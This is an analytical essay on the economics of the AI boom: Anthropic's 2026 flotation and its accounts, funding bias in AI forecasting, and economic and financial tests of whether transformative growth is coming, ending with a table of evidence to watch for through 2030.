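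Furman's other reason is that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high share price. If a company has a 2% chance of becoming worth $50 trillion and is otherwise worthless, its shares are worth $1 trillion. Effective altruists gave Bouchard a similar argument, that a 10% chance of AGI was reason enough to work on it. Furman's argument works only for shareholders, because someone who lends to the same company gets back only the loan and interest if it succeeds, and loses nearly everything in the other 98% of cases. As AI companies replace cash and shares with debt, his argument justifies less of the boom.

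## Anthropic's stock-market flotation

Furman's point about small chances fits AI developers better than anyone else in the boom, because one of them might dominate a huge market. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first major AI developer to sell its shares on the stock market. It first had to publish its accounts in a prospectus, and both camps have found support for their views in them.

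### What investors paid

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier flotation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before, shows that 97% of the shares on offer were new, so nearly all the money was to go to the company rather than to its earlier investors.

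The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but closed at $97.17. Blakeley (2026) reported in *Heads they win. Tails you lose* that they had fallen to about $85 by 21 November.

News outlets reported different values for Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading. ABC News reported roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026) reported $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. They probably counted different shares. At $97.17 a share, $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares and $1.3 trillion implies about 13.4 billion. The larger number is close to the company's "fully diluted" count, which includes shares it has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. The fully diluted value is better to compare with future profits, because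 the holders of the unissued shares will also have a claim on those profits.

### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The table shows later results in billions of dollars, based on figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first quarter is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

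| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | – | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.8 (144%) | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 5.4 (47%) | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, but growth slowed sharply during the year. Revenue would double every 2.3 months at the second quarter's growth rate, and every 5.4 months at the third quarter's. The company also added less revenue in dollars in the third quarter than in the second.

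Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. They cost about $600 million, and growth would have been 52% without them, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), the finance professor Aswath Damodaran gives three other causes: OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic ran short of computing power, and some customers moved to cheaper open models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) blames a period of less impressive models and expects growth to pick up again. A shortage of computing power would be good news for the company, because it means customers wanted more than it could sell, but a move to cheaper models would be bad news that could last.

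Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity it books years ahead. The other large item was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

### A loss that grew with the company's value

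Anthropic also reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, together more than three times its revenue for those nine months. Most of the losses came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and gives the lender the right to take 10 million shares instead of repayment. At $100 a share, that right is worth $1 billion. If the price rises to $500, the right is worth $5 billion, so the company records an extra $4 billion of debt and a $4 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. If the price then falls, the company records a gain.

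Anthropic's value was rising very fast. In May investors put $65 billion into it at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). As investors became more optimistic, Anthropic's reported loss grew. The real cost of the notes falls on earlier shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

Damodaran puts the charge for the first half at $72 billion and treats the remaining $8 billion or so as an operating loss. The prospectus gives an operating loss of only $693 million, so most of that $8 billion must also have come from outside the daily business. Despite the net loss, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, according to Mowshowitz.

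### $895 billion of future bills

Unlike the net loss, Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power will cost it money. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

*The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) uses the October version of Anthropic's prospectus to count $795 billion in payments over ten years, of which $516 billion is "broadly non-cancelable". If Anthropic spread the payments evenly, they would come to about $80 billion a year, including $52 billion it could not avoid. Its revenue is running at $68 billion a year, so if growth stopped now, the unavoidable payments would take three-quarters of its revenue and the full bill would exceed it.

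If growth continues, the same bills look modest. Damodaran reports that computing costs have fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. To keep an $80 billion bill at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $166 billion in annual revenue, 2.4 times its current pace. At the third quarter's growth rate, it would reach that level in seven months. The payments will probably start lower and rise, which gives Anthropic more time, but it will also need more computing power than it has ordered.

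Anthropic's customers have made no commitments of similar length. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. The five largest account for a quarter of revenue. If all five left, revenue would drop to about $51 billion a year, slightly less than the average unavoidable bill.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it has since raised $81 billion from the flotation and $26 billion from a private sale. Together these would pay its unavoidable bills for almost five years.

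OpenAI is still private, so outsiders must rely on leaks. LIMS's *AI's double bubble trouble* said OpenAI was on course to burn $8.5 billion of cash in 2025. At a Milken Institute (2026) panel in May, one speaker cited leaked internal documents in which OpenAI expected to burn $660 billion by 2030, or roughly $130 billion a year. Although that is less than the $895 billion Anthropic will pay, OpenAI's position is worse, because its figure is the shortfall after it has spent its revenue, while Anthropic's is before counting any revenue. OpenAI's commitments include the $300 billion Oracle contract and the 20-year lease in Ohio.

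### Two readings of the same accounts

Optimists point to how much Anthropic's customers spend. More than 1,900 of them each spent over $1 million in the past year, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Existing customers increased their spending about ninefold within a year, which firms would not do if they found the tools useless. This spending is some of the best evidence so far of demand from outside the circle of AI companies that fund each other, though some of Anthropic's customers may be start-ups spending investors' money.

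Bernstein and Cummings accept the growth and ask how much more of it the share price requires. Their method assumes that investors want 10% a year, that shares in 2031 will cost 21.3 times earnings, as technology shares do now, and that Anthropic will keep 23.7% of revenue as profit after tax. The revenue it needs in 2031 is then

value today × 1.10^5 ÷ 21.3 ÷ 0.237.

At Anthropic's flotation valuation of $1.5 trillion, this comes to about $480 billion a year. At $2 trillion it comes to about $640 billion, more than the $519 billion that Bernstein and Cummings give. Even $519 billion is over fourteen times Google's inflation-adjusted revenue five years after its own flotation.

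Revenue would have to grow about 48% a year for five years to reach $480 billion. It grew by roughly that percentage in the third quarter alone, so someone who holds the exponential view could consider the price conservative. But a business historian would consider it wildly optimistic, because growth rates usually fall as companies get larger.

The profit margin is as uncertain as the growth. Bernstein and Cummings assume an operating margin of 30%, but Anthropic's was 15% in the third quarter, even excluding the cost of employees' shares and the charity charge. If the margin stayed at 15%, the company would need $960 billion of revenue.

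In *Welcome to Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the economist Dean Baker agrees with Furman that cheaper AI will be good enough for most customers, which would make margins hard to raise. There are already signs of this. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that companies have begun to cap their spending on coding tools or to use cheaper Chinese models for part of the work.

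Baker also objects to valuing a company at a multiple of its revenue. In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street* (2026), he imagines a company with costs of $300 billion a year. If its revenue were also $300 billion, a multiple of five would value it at $1.5 trillion even though it made no profit. The objection is sound, but Baker exaggerates the costs when he writes that Anthropic owes several hundred billion dollars a year for computing. Bernstein and Cummings put the figure at about $80 billion.

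Neither reading depends on a low opinion of the technology. Bernstein and Cummings say AI may transform the economy. According to Gizmodo, Furman has said he worries more about a "financial valuation bubble" than a technological one. They disagree with the optimists about how long growth will last and who will keep the profits.

### A small chance of an enormous outcome

Furman's argument offers a way to defend the price without expecting Anthropic to succeed. Suppose that a company which dominated AI would be worth $20 trillion, and that Anthropic will otherwise be worth nothing. A price of $1.75 trillion is then fair if its chance of dominance is

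1.75 ÷ 20 = 8.75%,

or about 9%. An investor can think it 91% likely that the shares will become worthless and still pay that price. So the flotation is weak evidence that investors as a group believe in the exponential view.

The chance of dominance needed to justify the price depends on the assumptions. If Anthropic would still be worth $500 billion without dominating, the required chance falls to about 6%. If dominance takes ten years and investors want a return of 10% a year, $20 trillion is worth only $7.7 trillion today and the required chance rises to 23%. The argument also helps to explain why the price swung so much. The company lost about $540 billion of value between the peak on the first day and 21 November, but in the simple version of the calculation, investors only had to lower their estimate of the chance from about 10% to 8%.

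Nobody knows whether a $20 trillion valuation is realistic. By Bernstein and Cummings's ratios, a company worth that much needs about $4 trillion in annual revenue, equal to an eighth of American GDP. Acemoglu's forecast implies that all companies' AI combined will add less than $400 billion a year to American GDP within ten years. To expect $4 trillion in revenue, investors who believe him would have to assume that most of it came from abroad or was taken from other firms. They would therefore have reason to put the chance of a $20 trillion valuation far below 9%.

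Venture capitalists like to joke that the average of zero and infinity is infinity. *The Average of Zero and Infinity is* (The Blind Squirrel, 2026) argues that an investor who reasons this way should buy only one share, and that selling one share to each investor would not fund many data centres.

The Kelly formula, a standard rule for sizing bets, quantifies the joke's point. Investors who put the chance of dominance at 15% expect to get back 1.7 times their money on average, but with an 85% chance of losing it all. Under the formula, they would invest about 7% of their wealth. That limits any one investor more than it limits Anthropic, since funds can spread its shares among millions of savers who each own very little. The objection applies much more strongly to employees or donors who have most of their wealth in the company.

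### What the money could do to forecasting

Several of Anthropic's founders and early investors have ties to effective altruism. These investors include Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI forecasters.

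The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The founders won't lose control by giving away their equity, because a separate share with no right to profits gives them 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board.

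These sums would be far larger than the roughly $4 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to groups that measure and forecast AI, those groups would receive about $1.1 billion, or 23 times what Epoch AI has received from Coefficient Giving since 2022. Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the pledge.

The charge of bias is easy to make, because people who stand to gain if the world expects very powerful AI are paying for much of the research that predicts it. Researchers who want a grant in 2028 may hesitate to publish a forecast that would embarrass the donor. Funding can bias the research even if every researcher is honest, because donors can fund those who already agree with them.

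METR's heavily redacted report on faster progress at Anthropic came out shortly before the flotation, which adds to the suspicion. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently" meet its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. An investor would take that as a promise of growth, but crossing the threshold also burdens Anthropic with extra safety rules.

Effective altruists reply that METR takes no money from AI companies. They also point out that anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated AI, which is not what one would expect if they were trying to inflate share prices. Many effective altruists also want governments to slow AI down, which would cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money.

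Mowshowitz supplies some evidence for the last reply. He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Apparently its lawyers and bankers did not think that fear of extinction would help sell shares. But he also reports that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI. A forecast of fast progress therefore serves shareholders in a way that a warning of catastrophe does not, even when the same person publishes both.

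These replies answer the accusation of deliberate hype well, but they are less effective against the problem of donors choosing like-minded researchers. That could affect what researchers study and how they interpret ambiguous results, even if they report no false numbers. The best protection would be funding from people who own no AI shares, but the flotation makes that harder to arrange because the new donations will be so large.

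### What the sceptics have at stake

Sceptics have financial interests too, though smaller ones. Krugman's discussion with Bernstein and Furman opens with an advertisement for his new ebook. The Blind Squirrel's note ends with a coupon for a paid investment service. Phalippou (2026), who says he values Anthropic at under $1 billion, mentions his recent book on valuation in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion*. Burry had more direct reasons to want lower prices, because his fund disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir in the same month that he attacked the hyperscalers' accounts.

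None of them has anything like $112 billion at stake, but reputation can bias people as much as money. Gary Marcus has built a large audience by doubting the AI industry, and in August he wrote *Anthropic’s $30 trillion fantasy* (2026). Readers who subscribe for doubt may leave if he expresses less of it. An economist who has called a bubble in the newspapers also hurts their reputation by taking it back. But Furman volunteered that he had been wrong about Tesla, and Bernstein and Cummings wrote of Anthropic's valuation that "we could be wrong".

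## What evidence would prove each camp right or wrong

Admitting that you could be wrong is more useful if you also say what evidence would show it. Economists have proposed testing whether AI is about to transform the economy by looking for early signs in official statistics, bond prices and differences between industries.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" that would show whether growth was stagnating, holding steady or speeding up. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus, 2015; final journal version, 2021) defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year and lists seven signs that should appear as it gets closer.

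Computing became about 53% cheaper every year between 1940 and 2012, but Nordhaus points out that this need not speed up growth, because people can't eat electronic output. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between information and everything else. The weak-link models use the same measure. In a simple case with two inputs, capital and labour,

capital's income ÷ labour's income ∝ (price of capital ÷ wages)^(1 − σ).

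Suppose capital earns 40% of all income and its price halves relative to wages. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1.25, capital's share rises to 44%, because firms buy enough extra capital to outweigh the lower price. If σ is 0.5, the share falls to 32%, and labour becomes the bottleneck. Nordhaus used 1.25 in a typical simulation. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth in that simulation speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes.

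| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend more of their money on industries with fast productivity growth | They did not | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It had not | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Prices relative to wages fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
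| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Even the two positive results implied a distant date. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent rate of increase, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

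This conclusion assumes that slow trends stay slow, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny. Weak links could also keep growth looking ordinary until shortly before it accelerated sharply. The negative results are therefore good evidence that no explosion had begun, but only weakly suggest that none will occur in the 2030s.

### The latest readings

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows 12 indicators of economic transformation. On 1 July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six indicators neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. Four gave mild evidence of transformation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, gave strong evidence.

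The lab uses three of the signs Nordhaus proposed, and their pattern has hardly changed since 2015. Capital's share and information capital are still rising, and productivity growth is not clearly different from its past rate.

An indicator can also score as "strong evidence" just by continuing a trend that began long before modern AI, because the lab compares each indicator with the values it would expect if the indicator had stayed flat since 2010, apart from random variation. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing historical trends. A value in the top 5% of those expected values counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. If nothing had changed, two or three of the 12 indicators would still score mild or better by chance. Six did, but they are not independent, since software counts towards several of them.

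Nordhaus and the lab disagree about whether capital should grow faster than output before a singularity. Nordhaus expected it to, but the lab dropped this test because better machines would eventually produce more per unit of capital, so the ratio of capital to output could fall instead. Since the ratio might move in either direction, it can't show which camp is right.

Capital's share of income has kept rising in newer data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts workers' share of output outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. That leaves 47% for capital and other claims, 33 points short of Nordhaus's 80%. At the pace he measured, closing that gap would take 70 years. To reach 80% by the end of 2035, the share would have to rise by almost 4 points a year, which would be easy to see. Nordhaus also warned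 that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the earlier rise, so a falling labour share is not by itself a sign of AI.

One reply to the weak productivity figures is that statisticians miss the value of digital services. Nordhaus estimated how large this error could be. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and its benefits to them should appear in their own output. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians had understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus thought was surely too much, they would have understated growth for the whole economy by 0.25 points. (His paper prints 0.025, a tenth of the correct figure.) An error that size would be larger than the effect Acemoglu forecasts for AI, but far too small to hide explosive growth.

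### What interest rates should do

Unlike official statistics, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect AI to make them much richer should save less now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later, and that people who expect AI to kill them should also save less. Either way, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes that this should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

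In the simplest version,

r = ρ + g ÷ ε,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ covers impatience and the risk of dying, and ε measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and ε at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put ε between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, growth of 30% would mean a rate of 16%.

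Investors who are unsure about AI would push rates up much less. Suppose growth will be 1% a year for five years and might then jump to 30% a year for the next five. The table extends the formula to different degrees of confidence, with ρ at 1% and ε at 1.

| Chance that investors give to the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
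| 100% | 16.5% |

Rates rise slowly at first because a bond is still valuable if the jump never comes, which is when its owner will need the money most. In the same model, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years raises rates by about one percentage point.

In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong about it. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the ten-year real rate was elevated but within its historical range, and it counts this as mild evidence of transformation.

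Judging by interest rates, bond investors do not confidently expect growth to explode by the mid-2030s. That counts against anyone who claims that investors already share the exponential view. But investors could still see a 10% chance of an explosion. That would move interest rates by only 0.8 percentage points, which couldn't be distinguished from the effect of many other things. Interest rates are therefore not evidence against the effective altruists' argument that rests on a 10% chance.

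Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. Using forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were also followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so they amount to only a few independent cases, and none includes growth near 30%.

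Share prices, including Anthropic's, are a worse guide to investors' expectations about AGI than government bond yields. Faster growth would raise a company's future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, making those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless.

### Why interest rates might give the wrong answer

Few traders may take AGI seriously. Those who do could make a great deal of money, if they are right, by betting against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2% to 5%, a 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity would lose 58% of its value. But these traders would have to keep paying to hold the bet until other investors changed their minds, and they could not collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

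People might also want to save more if they expect AI to succeed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If AI invents a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life, an extra dollar could be worth more in the future than it is now, even to someone much richer. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates in this way. The link could also break if people cared only about how their spending compares with their neighbours'. Uncertainty lowers rates too. In Chow and colleagues' formula, if growth averages 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, uncertainty lowers the rate from 31% to 29%. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI also have another reason to save.

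High rates are also ambiguous because hyperscalers are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up even if the data centres never make a profit. Government deficits can also raise rates. Comparing rates across loan lengths helps separate these causes. Borrowing for construction should mainly raise rates for the next few years, while an expected explosion should raise them for the years after investors think it will begin. A rise confined to rates for the late 2030s would be much better evidence for the exponential view than a general rise.

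### The bet on American productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a public bet on productivity growth, registered on the website Long Bets. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a co-founder of Brynjolfsson's consulting company, Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth outside farming and government averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that it had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

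Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the average at 2.2% a year from the last quarter of 2019, one quarter before the bet began, to the third quarter of 2026. Productivity needs to grow only about 1.0% a year for the remaining three and a quarter years for him to win:

(9.75 × 1.8 − 6.5 × 2.2) ÷ 3.25 ≈ 1.0.

Revisions could still change this. Marketplace reported growth of 2.7% for 2024, and the bureau now puts it at 3.2%.

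Winning the bet would prove Brynjolfsson right about productivity, but not that AI was the cause. The 2.2% average growth rate is the same as the average since 1947. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) reports that even Gordon expected the pandemic to help a little by pushing firms to digitise.

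Brynjolfsson's co-author Daniel Rock thinks the AI gains in today's figures come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. If he is right, the first seven years of the bet provide almost no evidence about generative AI. Growth from 2027 to 2029 will be more informative, though Brynjolfsson could win even if it is slower than in the 2010s.

### Comparing industries

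Comparing industries comes closer to isolating AI's effect. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the economist Chad Syverson reasons that if AI is already raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the sectors that use AI most. Adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

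Syverson compares each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. The contribution is the sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. For example, a sector with 2% of hours whose productivity growth rises from 5% to 10% a year adds 0.1 percentage points to national growth. This weighting keeps a large gain in a tiny industry from dominating the results. But about half of the later period came before ChatGPT, so changes caused by the pandemic could look like effects of AI.

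Soto and colleagues found a fairly steady gap between industries highly exposed to AI and the rest, but newer evidence is more favorable to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. However, the sector includes software publishers and cloud companies, so part of the gain may come from selling AI instead of using it. A similar acceleration in finance, law or accounting, which mostly buy AI, would be much stronger evidence that using AI raises productivity.

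### Observations for 2027 to 2030

The table lists results that could show which camp is right before the end of 2030. A dagger (†) marks a threshold taken from a published forecast by someone in the dispute. The author chose the other thresholds, and a reader could reasonably set them higher or lower.

| Question | Counts against the exponential view | Counts against the hype critique | Settles nothing |
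|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, although nobody has deliberately slowed AI down† | AI meets Epoch AI's employee standard on most of its test tasks by the end of 2028 | A record score on a benchmark that models have almost mastered |
| Capability | METR's 50% time horizon is still under a working month at the end of 2028 | Firms can profitably automate 10% of tasks by 2030, twice what Acemoglu expects within a decade | One company releases a disappointing model |
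| Output | AI matches Karger's rapid scenario by 2030, but growth stays well below the 3.7% a year that AI experts forecast for that case† | GDP grows more than 7% in a year that doesn't follow a recession, beating the economists' likely range for the late 2040s† | Growth that comes from building data centres |
| Output | Most firms use AI heavily, but the industries most exposed to it pull no further ahead | TFP growth rises by a full point for three years, mainly in industries that use AI heavily | Productivity growth of about 2% a year |
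| Investors' returns | Customers cut their spending because the tools don't help them, even though prices have fallen | Anthropic earns more than $320 billion of revenue in 2030 and keeps about 24% of it as profit | AI shares fall by 30% |
| Investors' returns | No loss counts on its own, since investors can lose money on AI that works | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have free cash flow above $45 billion a quarter again while still expanding | Nvidia's sales to customers it helps to fund |

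METR's best measurement of the time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours. If the horizon were still under 167 hours at the end of 2028, the doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to more than nine. The Anthropic threshold is the revenue the company would need in 2030, growing 48% a year, to justify its flotation price in 2031 on Bernstein and Cummings's assumptions.

The last row excludes losses because a technology's potential does not guarantee profits for the companies leading it. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, illustrates this with an earlier boom whose enthusiasts were right about the technology's potential.

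None of these results would settle the matter alone, because most of the forecasts are probabilities. Lifland and colleagues gave a probability of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Suppose a sceptic gives it 5%, and a reader initially thinks the sceptic and a 65% forecaster are equally likely to be right. If such AI arrives in time, the odds favour the forecaster 65 to 5, and the reader should be 93% confident in the forecaster's view. If it doesn't, the odds become 35 to 95, and confidence falls to 27%. Had the forecaster said 35%, confidence would fall only to 41%. One missed deadline should therefore noticeably weaken the exponential view, but by much less than one success would weaken the sceptic's.

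The two camps' forecasts also cover different periods. Many of the exponential view's forecasts are for 2030 or earlier, while Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to 2034 and Jones and Tonetti's forecast of 4% more output is for 2040. Ordinary growth in 2030 would therefore not yet prove the economists right, although very fast growth by then could prove them wrong.

### Forecasts and warnings that cannot fail

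The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, so it has not avoided being wrong by postponing them each time they approached. However, its November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. That condition is sensible, because a government could halt the work, but it could also become an excuse, since companies are always slowing something for safety reasons. The group could prevent this by stating in advance what counts as a slowdown, such as a public agreement that halves the computing power used for training.

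Todd's advice to read an AI executive's "six months" as six to eighteen months raises a similar problem. It is a useful correction for optimism if set in advance, but someone who applied it only after a deadline had passed could defend any forecast that took less than three times as long as predicted to come true.

Some economic explanations are just as flexible. The productivity J-curve fits both a fall and a rise in productivity, so testing it requires a date by which productivity must rise. Brynjolfsson deserves credit for giving both a date and a number. Sceptics who say that new technologies take decades should do the same.

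Bubble warnings often have no date. When Furman called Tesla a bubble in 2017, he did not say how far the shares would fall or by when, so no later price could strictly prove him wrong. If they crashed tomorrow, after their enormous rise, someone could still say he had been early.

Such a warning becomes less useful over time, even if the share price grows at an ordinary rate. A price that rises 7% a year almost doubles in ten years. A 50% crash would then return it to roughly its level on the day of the warning, so an investor who had ignored the advice would have lost almost nothing.

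Furman could have made the call testable by predicting, for example, that Tesla would trade below its April 2017 price five years later. In *bubbel trubbel* he instead says that his view of AI changes from day to day. No event can refute that either, but he is admitting doubt, not making a forecast.

Forecasts that name a date are easier to learn from. Covello gave important uses of AI until the end of 2025 to emerge. By then programmers had found some, and investors had not lost interest. In *Why aren't Americans partying like it's 1999* (October 2025), Krugman admitted that he and most economists had expected tariffs to be that year's big economic story, a mistake he could recognise because the forecast had named a year.

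A warning about AI shares can meet the same standard without predicting when they will crash. Bernstein and Cummings calculate the revenue and profit margin that Anthropic needs by 2031 to justify its price. If Anthropic reaches both, they were wrong to call the price fantastical, even if its shares have crashed in the meantime.
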